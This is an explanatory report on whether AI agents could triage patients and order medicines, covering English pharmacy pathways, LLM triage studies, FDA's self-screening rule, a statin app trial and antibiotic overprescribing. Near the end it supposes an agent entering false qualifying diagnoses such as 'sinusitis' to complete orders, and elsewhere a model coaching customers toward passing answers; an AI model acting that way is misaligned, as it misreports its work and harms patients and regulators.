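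A pharmacy earns its fee when a consultation passes a "gateway point" on the flowchart. In the revision, NHS England also moved some of these points so that pharmacies can claim the fee for giving self-care advice. The pharmacist can therefore refuse an antibiotic without losing the fee. A company paid only when its agent ordered something would have a worse incentive.

#### The Ohio woman under the English rules

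In her text to her sister, the Ohio woman mentions burning, one key symptom, and says this is the second time since summer. The UK Health Security Agency counts the current episode towards the total, so if both episodes fall within six months, she has a recurrent infection and the pathway excludes her. She would then need a urine culture and a prescriber to look into why the infections keep returning.

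An agent could work that out at two in the morning from the text alone. If this were her first infection, though, the agent would not have enough information, because her messages don't indicate whether her urine is cloudy, her back hurts or she might be pregnant. Her watch might show that she got up twice in the night, but not why.

Pharmacists in England may assess patients for these pathways in person or over a good video link, but not by telephone, according to Community Pharmacy England, so a text message wouldn't be enough either. They must also notify the patient's GP practice by the next working day.

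### Scoring a sore throat

The sore throat pathway, for adults and children aged five and over, uses a score called FeverPAIN. The patient gets one point for each of the following:

- a fever over 38°C
- pus on the tonsils
- seeking help within three days of the first symptoms
- severely inflamed tonsils
- no cough or runny nose

A patient who scores 0 or 1 gets advice and over-the-counter pain relief. For a score of 2 or 3, the pharmacist gives the same treatment but invites the patient to return if the throat is no better in three to five days, and may then reconsider an antibiotic. For a score of 4 or 5, the pharmacist can offer an antibiotic immediately if the symptoms are severe. The usual choice is five days of phenoxymethylpenicillin, with alternatives for people who are allergic to penicillin.

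Patients can report three of the five items, but someone has to look at the tonsils for the other two. An agent that worked only from typed answers could therefore count at most three points, which is below the threshold for an immediate antibiotic. A photograph might supply the other two, if the patient could take a clear one and the model could read it.

The item about seeking help early, which earns a point because people who feel very ill tend to seek help sooner, poses a subtler problem. If an agent noticed a message about a sore throat on the first evening and started the assessment itself, nearly everyone would get that point, including people who would never have gone to a pharmacy. Patients with a given score would then be healthier, as a group, than patients with the same score who had sought help themselves.

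As with urinary infections, the pharmacist first checks for red flags, including noisy breathing, signs of an abscess, and illnesses such as scarlet fever and glandular fever. A patient who is drooling, distressed and struggling to swallow or speak may have epiglottitis, a swelling that can block the airway. The pathway warns pharmacists not to examine that patient's throat, because doing so could close the airway completely. An agent that asked for a photograph of the tonsils before checking for these signs could endanger the patient.

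Pharmacists in England do not test for strep, the bacterium that penicillin is meant to kill. Pharmacists in Wales can supply antibiotics at a lower score, 2 or above, if a rapid test finds strep.

### What models get right from a written case

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Researchers usually test it with vignettes, which are short written cases that already contain the important facts. These tests measure how well a model judges a case once someone else has collected the information.

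Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health this way soon after its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases across 21 specialties and presented each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race, insurance, or whether someone played down the symptoms. Three doctors decided how urgent each case was. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but rated more than half of the cases that needed emergency care as less urgent than they were. In one asthma case it described early signs of respiratory failure and still advised the patient to wait. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the US association of family doctors (AAFP), reports that ChatGPT Health also overstated the urgency of 65 percent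 of non-urgent cases.

The emergency figure is less reliable than it sounds. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the released data and found that the figure came from only four of the 60 cases. Two were asthma attacks and two were diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. ChatGPT Health was wrong in 33 of the 64 responses to versions of these cases. It was wrong in one of the four responses to the plain versions, which had no added details.

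Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the 60 plain cases to six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, which required a letter from A to D and prohibited follow-up questions, the models chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8 percent of the time. ChatGPT Health had scored 80 percent on the same cases. The models scored 78.7 percent when they answered patient-style messages in their own words, and 84.4 percent when they answered those messages with a single letter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, so the effect of the format now matters more than the scores themselves.

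The models underrated the urgency of the four emergency cases in 17 percent of responses under the original instructions and 50 percent in free text. In every free-text error, the model advised the patient to see someone the same day, which counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". In 60 percent of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model asked the patient to check or report. That is reasonable in a conversation, where the patient can reply, but not when an agent is working while she sleeps.

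An earlier experiment by the same team shows a different danger, which is that the answer format can change a model's recommendation. They gave five models an asthma case 25 times each, asking for either a multiple-choice letter or ordinary advice. In ordinary advice, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times out of 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose it, while two Claude models still chose it every time.

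The researchers treat this mainly as a problem with the test, but for an agent it would also be a problem with the product. A protocol ends in a choice among a few fixed actions, so the agent either orders an antibiotic or doesn't. If the model picks the wrong action, the patient gets it even if the model explained the danger correctly. A company would need to test the exact step that triggers the order, since good advice in a chat window doesn't guarantee a good choice there.

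Having the agent refer whenever it is unsure can catch such mistakes only if the agent knows when it is unsure. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which 15 chatbots rated the urgency of 112 psychiatric cases and their confidence in each answer. They underrated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in all 23. They reported high confidence in nearly 96 percent of all their answers, so the confidence ratings were almost useless for deciding which cases a human should see. Fixed red flags avoid this problem because they apply regardless of anyone's confidence. For example, a temperature of 38.5°C takes a woman out of the urinary pathway.

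### When a layperson supplies the facts

The Oxford study mentioned earlier, in which chatbots did far better alone than with ordinary users, shows where accuracy was lost. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that someone might face at home and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

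Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was an internet search.

The models named at least one relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when given the whole scenario directly, but in only 66 to 73 percent, depending on the model, when conversing with participants. Participants then left many of those conditions out of their final answers. So some accuracy was lost because the models didn't get the facts they needed, and more was lost because people didn't use the models' suggestions.

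The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using chatbots. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next, but most people in every group chose wrongly, and they tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The models working alone were not especially good at this either, choosing the right response 56.3 percent of the time. Their ability to identify what a patient might have was therefore a poor guide to their ability to decide where to send her.

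Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

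An agent that acts by itself would avoid the second loss, since it doesn't need to persuade anyone to follow its conclusion. But it would also remove a chance to catch errors. In some of the Oxford conversations, participants noticed that the model had made a mistake and corrected it. The first loss would remain unless the agent asked better questions than those chatbots did or found the answers in her records.

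Newer models may well ask better questions, but the 2026 triage tests can't show whether they do, because no layperson took part. The Oxford participants were reading a script and weren't ill themselves. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out more.

Companies could try to avoid the cost of recruiting people by having a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues also tested this. The simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61 percent of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and they had trouble with different scenarios. A company that relied on simulated patients could therefore fix the wrong failures.

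A pharmacist following the urinary flowchart deals with part of this problem by asking every patient the same questions, including one about back pain, so the patient doesn't have to know that it matters. An agent could do the same, and a fixed set of questions is probably safer here than an open conversation. The patient still has to be awake and answer honestly. Someone who has decided that she wants the antibiotic can learn which answers will get it, especially if the software lets her start again.

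### What a watch adds

A watch records data without the patient having to remember or describe anything. The best-known trials of using wearables to detect illness took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data*, Alavi and colleagues (2022) monitored 3,318 people with an alert system based on heart rate and step counts. Of the 84 who caught the virus, 67 (80 percent) had an alert and either developed symptoms later or never did. The first signs in the data typically appeared three days before the symptoms. Other respiratory infections also set off alerts, as did stress, alcohol and travel, although on fewer days.

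Detecting that something is wrong is easier than identifying what it is. *Wearable sensor data and self-reported symptoms for COVID-19 detection* (Quer et al., 2021) reports on people who already felt ill, of whom 54 had tested positive and 279 negative. Given one randomly chosen person from each group, a model using symptoms alone ranked the positive person higher 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding watch data raised this to 80 percent, so the model still ranked one in five pairs wrongly, at a time when doctors and patients were all looking for the same disease.

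A urinary infection would be harder to identify. A kidney infection could explain the Ohio woman's raised heart rate and wrist temperature, but so could a cold, a few glasses of wine or the second half of her menstrual cycle. An uncomplicated bladder infection often causes no fever.

Under the English pathway, her watch data count against the antibiotic, because a real fever would mean a same-day referral. The watch can't confirm a fever because it measures how far the skin temperature at her wrist is from her usual readings, while the pathway sets a limit for body temperature. The sensible next step is to check her temperature with a thermometer.

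This suggests that an agent can fairly safely use wearable data to stop an order or prompt a question. If the reading is a false alarm, the woman loses a few minutes or makes an unnecessary appointment. An agent should put less trust in a normal reading. The pandemic alert system missed a fifth of the infected people, so an agent shouldn't skip a question about fever because the watch data looks normal.

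### An illustrative calculation for strep

Even a fairly accurate inference can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of the people it assesses have the disease. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 adults with a sore throat have strep, which is a plausible proportion. In its 2012 guideline, the Infectious Diseases Society of America attributed 5 to 15 percent of adults' visits for sore throat to strep, and 20 to 30 percent of children's.

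Suppose an agent uses messages, records and watch data to infer who has strep, and that it correctly flags 80 percent of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 80 percent of those who don't (its specificity). In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have strep, the agent would flag 80 people with strep and 180 without it. Only 31 percent of the 260 people flagged would have strep.

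Then everyone flagged takes a rapid strep test. In a Cochrane review of studies in children, Cohen and colleagues (2016) found that these tests had an average sensitivity of about 86 percent and a specificity of about 95 percent. At those rates, the test would find 69 of the 80 with strep and give a false positive for 9 of the 180 without it.

| Group | With strep | Without strep | Share with strep |
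|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a sore throat | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Flagged by the agent | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Flagged, then positive on a rapid test | 69 | 9 | 88% |

If the agent ordered penicillin on its inference alone, 180 people would take it for an infection they did not have. With the test, that number would fall to 9, but 31 of the 100 people with strep would go undetected, 20 because the agent never flagged them and 11 because the test missed them.

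The 88 percent assumes that the test and the agent make their mistakes independently, which may not be true. If the test were also more likely to be wrong about the people the agent misjudged, so that its specificity among them was 85 percent, 27 of them would test positive and the final share would drop to 72 percent. Even a correct positive result can come from a harmless carrier, whom neither the agent's inference nor the test would reliably identify.

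The proportion of people who have strep to begin with matters just as much. People who go to a pharmacy have already decided that their throat is bad enough for the trip. An agent that reads everyone's messages would also pick up people with a dry throat after a concert. If only 20 in 1,000 people had strep, the same agent would flag 212, of whom 16 (8 percent) would have it. Even after a positive rapid test, a flagged person's chance of having strep would be only about 58 percent.

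## Medicines that people can obtain by screening themselves

If shops may sell a medicine without a prescription, only the buyer has to decide whether it suits her, which she usually does by reading the box. An agent that orders the medicine with her permission takes no decision away from a clinician, so this is legally the simplest route for the agent. But the regulator must first conclude that ordinary people can make the decision well, and it has never concluded this for most serious medicines.

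### What the label has to achieve

In the US that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Federal law defines which drugs require a prescription, and companies may sell all others without one. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), a final rule on screening by app or questionnaire, notes that nearly every drug can do some harm, so the legal test is whether a drug needs a practitioner's supervision. Supervision includes tasks that a layperson generally can't do, such as taking a proper history, choosing laboratory tests, making a diagnosis and adjusting the treatment later.

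When a drug is sold on an ordinary shelf, its label has to make up for the lack of professional supervision. People must be able to recognise the condition, work out whether the drug suits them (FDA calls this self-selection) and take it properly.

Companies test these abilities in members of the public. In a label comprehension study, people read a draft label and answer questions about it. In a self-selection study, they decide whether they could take the drug themselves, and researchers compare their decisions with their medical facts. In an actual use trial, they take the drug at home without supervision. FDA expects self-selection studies to exclude very few people, and it wants the share of participants with limited literacy to match the share among US adults. Correct self-selection includes deciding not to take a drug, as someone with kidney disease should usually do with ibuprofen.

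Most nonprescription drugs treat minor symptoms or illnesses that go away on their own, but FDA has approved some for more serious uses. In March 2023 it approved a nonprescription naloxone spray, so people can now buy the drug without any paperwork. Washington's pharmacists had previously supplied naloxone under a statewide standing order. In July 2023 FDA approved Opill, a daily contraceptive pill. Since 2013 women have also been able to buy a skin patch for overactive bladder, a long-term condition, without a prescription.

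The same drug can require a prescription for some conditions or ages but not others. Americans can buy the nasal spray Nasonex for allergies, but need a prescription to use it for chronic sinus inflammation with nasal polyps. The allergy medicine Xyzal is available without a prescription for year-round allergies from the age of two, but younger children need a prescription because the diagnosis is harder in infants. In both cases, the need for a prescription depends on whether a layperson can make the diagnosis.

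### Adding a step before the sale

Some drugs are kept from nonprescription sale only because the decision to use them is too complicated for a label. FDA's 2024 rule lets a company add an "additional condition for nonprescription use", a step that the customer must complete before buying or using the drug. In FDA's example of an imaginary Drug X, the customer fills in a questionnaire on the company's website, the site calculates her risk of a serious side effect, and she can buy the drug only if the score is acceptable. A doctor could do the same calculation, but FDA thinks some of this work no longer requires one.

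The rule took effect four months later than planned. FDA published it on 26 December 2024 with an effective date of 27 January 2025. After the new president froze pending regulations, FDA (2025) moved the date to 21 March, and a second FDA notice (2025) moved it to 27 May.

A company that wants to use the route must submit a separate application, even if it already sells the drug on prescription. Besides the usual evidence that the drug is safe and effective, the application has to cover:

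- whether the condition is meant to ensure correct selection, correct use or both
- why it is necessary and how it works
- exactly what the customer must do or answer to pass
- data showing that the label alone isn't enough
- data showing that people select or use the drug correctly with the condition in place
- how the company will run it, for example through a website or a phone line

The requirement that companies prove the label isn't enough drew many objections. Companies complained that they would have to "fail first", running a study they expected to go badly before they could test the product they wanted to sell. FDA replied that the proof need not come from a failed study, but it kept the requirement because every extra step keeps some people from a drug they could have used safely. It recommends that companies improve the label as far as they can before turning to an app.

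FDA also rejected requests to confine these drugs to pharmacies or to make customers talk to a pharmacist first. The agency reasoned that if a drug is safe without a practitioner once the customer has passed the screen, a compulsory consultation would only make it harder to get. England could put a drug like this in its pharmacist-supervised class. Under the American rule, the software has to screen customers adequately without a pharmacist there to notice that someone looks unwell or doesn't understand the question.

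The agency decides for each drug how often customers must repeat the screening. Its example is a questionnaire at the first purchase and every three months after that. This schedule would make sense for a drug that becomes unsafe if a customer's kidneys deteriorate or they start another medicine.

#### When the condition fails

A customer who doesn't pass the screening can't buy the drug. Neither can a customer who hasn't completed it because the website is down, since the company must prevent any sale without a completed screening. FDA may approve a second way to complete it, such as an automated telephone line, so that customers can still be screened if one method fails.

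If the screening system fails, the company has to report the failure to FDA within 15 calendar days of having the basic facts, even if nobody was hurt, and keep the records for ten years. A program that miscalculates a risk score and turns away someone who should have passed has also failed, because the same mistake could let through someone who shouldn't pass. A company that runs the condition differently from the way FDA approved it is illegally selling a misbranded drug, and FDA can withdraw its approval if the company doesn't correct the problem.

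However, these reports cover only departures from the approved design. If a woman misreads a question, answers incorrectly and gets the drug, the system has worked as designed, so her case apparently wouldn't count as a failure. FDA might hear about it only if she was harmed and someone reported the harm.

In some ways the arrangement resembles a standing order without the nurse, since the company both writes the criteria and applies them. But someone else must approve the criteria, and the company must report its failures.

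### No approvals so far

In July 2026, FDA still reported that it had approved no drug with such a condition, on its web page *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), which has the same title as the rule. No news of an approval had emerged by early December. Refusals are harder to rule out, because a company doesn't have to announce that it has applied.

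The delay has come despite political support. An executive order in April 2025 called for more drugs to move to nonprescription sale, according to Duke-Margolis' *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs Transcript* (2026), which records a meeting where FDA officials spoke. In December 2025 FDA asked the public for ideas, and FDA Law Blog's *Here's Looking at You, OTC Drugs* (2025) suggested that the shortage of new products may have been one reason. Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, argued in early 2026 that "everything should be over-the-counter" unless it is addictive, unsafe or needs monitoring. Duke-Margolis' *Discussion Guide Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs* (2026), from the same meeting, asked how new tools could handle laboratory tests for a first diagnosis, combine several pieces of personal health information and check for serious drug interactions.

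Money may be a larger obstacle. FDA estimates that developing a nonprescription drug with an additional condition costs about $47.3 million, compared with $31.1 million for an ordinary one. The rule also lets the prescription version stay on the market, including cheap generic copies. CHPA (2024), the trade association for makers of nonprescription medicines, likes the use of technology but fears that this competition will discourage companies from applying. FDA calls that concern speculative. By its figures, when a drug switches from prescription to nonprescription sale, about 60 percent of purchases come from people who had never taken it, and revenue rises by about $112 million a year.

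Patients have a good reason to want both the prescription and nonprescription versions, because insurers usually stop paying for a drug once it becomes nonprescription (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Push for Nonprescription Drugs Risks Cost Shift to Consumers*, 2026). Someone whose insurance covers the prescription tablets could keep getting them that way, while someone without a doctor could use the questionnaire. The provision that makes the route less attractive to manufacturers therefore also protects people who can't afford the full price.

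### The rosuvastatin trial

The best evidence that people can screen themselves with software comes from a trial of rosuvastatin, a statin. Statins lower LDL cholesterol, which reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes. They are an obvious candidate for self-screening because they are cheap and well studied, and many people who would benefit don't take them. But high cholesterol has no symptoms, so people need a blood test to detect it, and the decision to treat depends on several numbers.

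Companies had tried to sell statins over the counter with only a label to guide buyers. According to Clinical Correlations' *Over-the-Counter Statins?*, between 52 and 72 percent of people in studies of these products correctly judged whether a statin was right for them, and in some studies as few as 1 percent understood all the criteria. The FDA approved none of the products. Steven Nissen, the Cleveland Clinic cardiologist who presented the new trial, attributed this in Healio's *Web app can help patients determine if they qualify for a statin* (2024) to concern that people would take statins they didn't need or couldn't safely use.

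The manufacturer AstraZeneca and Cleveland Clinic tested a web application instead. Cleveland Clinic's *Technology-Assisted Approach Shows Success in Pinpointing Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* describes an earlier study that compared people's assessments of their own eligibility with clinicians'. A later, larger trial, TACTiC, also followed people while they took the drug.

Participants entered their age and other personal details, medical history, current medicines, blood pressure and cholesterol results. The application used the criteria in the 2018 American cholesterol guidelines to tell each person that they could use the drug, should ask a doctor, or should not use it. It also displayed key parts of the proposed label, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use*. Clinicians assessed the same people separately.

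The American College of Cardiology's summary *TACTiC* (2024) describes 1,196 participants with a median age of 63, of whom 39.6 percent were women. About 79 percent were White and 12 percent Black, and 4.1 percent had limited literacy. Their median ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event was 10.1 percent, and 910 of them qualified for the drug.

The results, as reported by Cleveland Clinic (2024), were good:

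| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Initial selection matched the clinician's assessment | 90.7% |
| Appropriate use among those who entered the six-month treatment period | 98.1% |
| Average change in LDL cholesterol | 35.5% lower |
| Stopped the drug because of an adverse event | 7.1% |

No participant had a serious adverse event that the investigators linked to the drug.

A mismatch rate of 9.3 percent is about 111 of the 1,196 participants. The figure combines people the application wrongly accepted with those it wrongly turned away, although wrongly accepting someone is usually more dangerous. Because the application follows fixed rules, most mismatches presumably came from what people typed in. That would fit the Oxford chatbot experiment, where laypeople also left out or garbled facts. The statin application had the advantage of asking for every fact it needed, and several of those were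 numbers from a laboratory report or a blood pressure monitor.

#### What the design could not show

AstraZeneca's *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)*, the trial's registry entry, lists a single group of participants, who all used the app. No comparison group chose from a label alone, so the trial can't show how much the app added. The earlier label studies suggest that it added a lot, but they tested other people and other labels. The lack of a comparison group also matters for approval. Citeline's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step* suggested that rosuvastatin could be the first drug submitted for approval under the new rule, but noted that the applicant would still have to show that ordinary labelling doesn't work.

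The trial also didn't include anyone who got a statin from a doctor in the usual way, so we can't tell whether the application does better or worse than normal care. Cholesterol fell by more than a third, which is hard to explain without the drug, so most participants must have been taking their tablets. But six months is too short to find out whether they would have fewer heart attacks, or whether they would keep taking the tablets for years with nobody reminding them.

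Clinicians also interviewed the participants at the end of the study. People who know that someone will check may enter their blood pressure more carefully than people who just want to finish an online order. In the trial, 4.1 percent of participants had limited literacy. The share among US adults is almost certainly higher, and people with limited literacy are the most likely to struggle with a web form.

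The result doesn't easily apply to the Ohio woman. Someone with high cholesterol can wait a week for a blood test, and if the application wrongly accepts her, she or her doctor will often have time to notice. A woman with burning and a possible kidney infection has to judge her own symptoms while she feels ill. FDA hasn't excluded antibiotics from the route. Some commenters on the rule asked for nonprescription antibiotics, but the agency declined to discuss particular drugs. An applicant would need a trial in women with urinary symptoms to show that the questions identify those who need to see a clinician that day.

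### A trial that stalled

An attempt to sell a drug without a prescription can stall before the company applies for approval. Opella, then Sanofi's consumer health business, planned an actual use trial to support nonprescription sales of the erectile dysfunction drug Cialis in the US, but FDA put the trial on hold in 2022. According to pharmaphorum's *Could OTC Cialis for erectile dysfunction reach the US?*, the agency objected to the trial's design and protocol.

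The FDA lifted the hold in January 2025. Clinical Trials Arena reported that this made Cialis the first drug of its type in the US to reach an actual use trial. An over-the-counter version was already available in the UK.

Cialis shows why such a trial can be risky. Men who take nitrates for chest pain can suffer a dangerous fall in blood pressure if they also take Cialis, and erectile dysfunction is common in men with heart disease. If a trial lets men choose for themselves, some who take nitrates may also take Cialis, which is the mistake the trial is meant to measure. The designers need a way to stop those men before they take a tablet, without helping so much that the trial no longer shows what they would do alone. A test of a prescribing agent on real patients would have the same problem.

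### Fixed questionnaires and conversational models

The statin application collected the same facts from everyone and applied the same rules. A conversational model such as ChatGPT generates its next question from what the user has just written, and the wording may differ each time. FDA's rule doesn't prohibit such a model, because the agency refused to require or exclude any technology. The rule also distinguishes the key elements of a condition, including the answers a customer must give, from how they are delivered. A company could perhaps use a model to read fixed questions aloud, but it would have a much harder time getting approval for a model that determined both the questions and who passed.

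Testing is part of the difficulty. A questionnaire with 12 yes-or-no questions has 4,096 possible sets of answers, and a computer can check the outcome of each in seconds. If the questionnaire also asks for a blood pressure reading, the company must also check the values around each cut-off. It can then be certain what the software will do with people's answers, though it still has to find out whether people understand the questions.

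No such list exists for conversations, so testers can only take samples. If a model approves no sales that it should have refused in 300 test conversations, its true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 1 percent, because a model with that rate would make no wrong approvals in 300 conversations about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). Over 100,000 conversations, that rate would produce about 1,000 wrong sales. Even this estimate assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Models can also answer the same case differently from one run to the next, as GPT-5.2 did in the asthma test.

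Model updates add to the difficulty. A company with an approved condition has to report changes to FDA in a supplement to its application or, for some changes, in an annual report. FDA also warns that substantially changing the label after an actual use trial has begun may invalidate the trial. AI companies often replace a model within months, and a new version may ask about chest pain in a way that trial participants never saw. The drug company could keep using the version it tested for as long as the AI company kept it running, but that model would become increasingly outdated.

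Failures would also be harder to define for a model than for a questionnaire. A questionnaire that skips the question about pregnancy has plainly departed from what FDA approved, and the 15 days begin. But if a model asks "any chance you're expecting?" and the customer thinks it means a parcel, reasonable people could disagree about whether it asked the question. The company would have to read many transcripts to find such cases. Makers of generic copies would also struggle, because their conditions must have the same key elements as the original, and a model's behaviour is far harder to copy than a list of questions.

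One argument for using a model is that a fixed form can't detect when someone has misunderstood it. If a man answers no to "Do you have kidney disease?" but writes in the next box that he has dialysis three times a week, a model would probably detect the contradiction. It could also explain an unfamiliar word to someone who reads poorly or translate the question for someone who speaks little English. Some of the 111 mismatches in the statin trial might have been avoided if participants had been able to ask what a question meant.

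The easiest design to approve probably combines fixed software with an AI model. The software would ask the required questions and decide whether the sale could go ahead. The model would explain the questions and could stop a sale if something seemed wrong, but it could never allow one that the software had refused. A mistake by the model would then mostly send someone to the doctor unnecessarily. Some danger would remain, because the model could coach customers towards the answers that pass while explaining the questions.

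FDA expects companies to guard against people who misrepresent themselves, and suggests identifying each user, asking users to declare that their answers are true, and detecting bots. It accepts that a caregiver may complete the screening for a child or an older relative. An agent that answers for its user is somewhat like a caregiver, but a bot detector would presumably block it.

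## Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing

A patient who takes an antibiotic for a cold usually gets better, because colds go away by themselves. She may credit the antibiotic and ask for it next time. An agent trained on users' feedback could wrongly learn from thousands of patients like her that antibiotics cure colds.

The CDC counts an antibiotic prescription as inappropriate if the patient's condition doesn't call for one, as with bronchitis, or if the drug, dose or duration is wrong. Unnecessary prescriptions are hard to prevent because viruses and bacteria cause similar sore throats, coughs and blocked noses. Even bacterial infections often clear up without treatment, as many ear and sinus infections do. In the meantime the patient feels ill, and antibiotics are the one remedy she can't buy without a prescription.

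The drug can also harm her. Diarrhoea and allergic reactions are well-known risks, and an antibiotic can disturb the gut enough for *Clostridioides difficile* to cause a serious bowel infection. Taking the drug can delay the right diagnosis too. If the Ohio woman's burning comes from chlamydia, three days of nitrofurantoin won't cure it, and she may wait another week before she decides the tablets have failed.

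Much of the remaining harm comes from antibiotic resistance and falls on other people. *Assessing the impact of using a patient counselling prompt* (Parekh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that resistant infections caused 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019. One course adds almost nothing to that total, so a patient who thinks only of herself may reasonably want to try an antibiotic that probably won't help. Her doctor is supposed to consider the harm to others, but a personal agent works for one user, so it will ignore that harm unless its developer or the law writes rules that account for it.

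### How much prescribing is unnecessary

The usual US estimate is that at least 28 percent of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions are unnecessary. It is based on data from 2010 to 2015, and CDC's *Improve Outpatient Antibiotic Use*, a set of graphics updated in February 2026, applies it to doctors' offices and emergency departments. The July 2026 version of CDC's *The Core Elements of Outpatient Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2025) puts unnecessary use at "up to 30%". Since CDC gives nearly the same number as both a minimum and a maximum, it is best read as a rough and rather old estimate of somewhat over a quarter. For acute respiratory illnesses alone, *Prevalence of Unnecessary Antibiotic Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Illnesses* (Schwarze, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at up to 50 percent.

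Newer data suggest that prescribing has improved. Kim, Schwarze and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Changes in Antibiotic Use in the Outpatient Setting*, compared US insurance claims from 2019 and 2022. They sorted diagnoses by whether an antibiotic is indicated (pneumonia, for example), sometimes indicated (sinusitis) or not indicated (bronchitis). Among visits in the last group, the share that led to an antibiotic fell by 47 percent for adults aged 20 to 64, and by 34 percent for both children and people aged 65 or over.

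Part of that fall may come from Covid-19, which Kim and colleagues include among the conditions that don't need an antibiotic. Many patients came in with Covid in 2022, and none did in 2019. If few of them got antibiotics, the overall share would have dropped even with no change in how doctors treated bronchitis.

Prescribing in 2022 was heaviest for conditions that sometimes need an antibiotic, with children receiving 60 antibiotics for them per 100 patient-years. A diagnosis code can't show which of those prescriptions were right, since two children with sinusitis may need different treatment. Sore throats are also in this group, so a consumer's agent would often face cases in which even a correct diagnosis doesn't determine whether an antibiotic is needed.

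### Telemedicine, urgent care and family doctors

Direct-to-consumer telemedicine companies connect patients by phone or video to a clinician who usually doesn't know them. Kristin Ray, a paediatrician in Pittsburgh, and her colleagues compared these visits with urgent care and primary care, using 2015 and 2016 claims from an insurer that covered nearly four million children. All the children had acute respiratory infections, and the researchers matched visits by age, region, diagnosis and other factors. CIDRAP's *Study finds high rate of antibiotic prescribing in kids' telemedicine visits* gives the results:

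| | Direct-to-consumer telemedicine | Urgent care | Primary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched visits | 4,604 | 38,408 | 485,201 |
| Antibiotic prescribed | 52% | 42% | 31% |
| Treatment followed guidelines | 59% | 67% | 78% |
| Antibiotic prescribed for a viral infection | 56% | 34% | 20% |

Ray's team suggested that the telemedicine doctors may have prescribed "just to be safe" because they couldn't look in a child's ear, swab a throat or see medical records. An agent with access to the child's records would remove only the last of these difficulties.

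The evidence on adults is less clear. The same team had found similar prescribing rates for adults in all three settings. The meta-analysis *Outpatient antibiotic prescribing for common infections via telemedicine versus face-to-face visits* pooled six studies of upper respiratory infections, in which 39.9 percent of telemedicine patients and 29.2 percent of face-to-face patients got antibiotics. Four of the studies found more prescribing by telemedicine, one found less and one found no significant difference.

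Two later studies of children help separate the effect of video visits from the effect of the company providing them. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) compared only telemedicine visits, using claims from 2022. Children received antibiotics after 28.9 percent of 14,202 visits with primary care practices and 37.2 percent of 14,627 matched visits with direct-to-consumer companies.

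In *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections*, Ray, Wittman and colleagues (2026) then examined 449,630 visits to 694 US primary care practices in 2023, 11,482 of them by telemedicine. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that doctors prescribed antibiotics at 34.6 percent of telemedicine visits and 46.8 percent of in-person visits. The studies covered different diagnoses, so their rates aren't comparable with each other. But the companies' doctors prescribed more than practices that used the same technology, and together the studies suggest that distance alone doesn't increase prescribing.

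#### How the diagnosis can hide the problem

Wittman and colleagues also checked whether the treatment fitted the diagnosis the doctor recorded. The companies and the practices each departed from guidelines about 20 percent of the time. The companies' doctors prescribed more antibiotics because they more often recorded a diagnosis that can justify one, at 28.4 percent of visits compared with 19.0 percent at the practices. Sinusitis diagnoses accounted for much of this difference.

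Sinusitis also stands out in the 2026 study, where doctors diagnosed it at 14.7 percent of telemedicine visits and 4.9 percent of in-person visits. They diagnosed ear infections far less often by telemedicine than in person. The difference between the two diagnoses may arise because doctors can diagnose sinusitis from the patient's account but have to see the eardrum to be confident of an ear infection. Parents may also have taken children with earache to the clinic instead. A third possibility is diagnostic shifting, in which a doctor who has decided to prescribe records a diagnosis that justifies the prescription.

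An AI agent could do the same without anyone intending it. If the agent had to enter a qualifying diagnosis before ordering a drug, and its developer had trained it to complete orders, it might learn to enter "sinusitis" for many colds.

#### Missed illness

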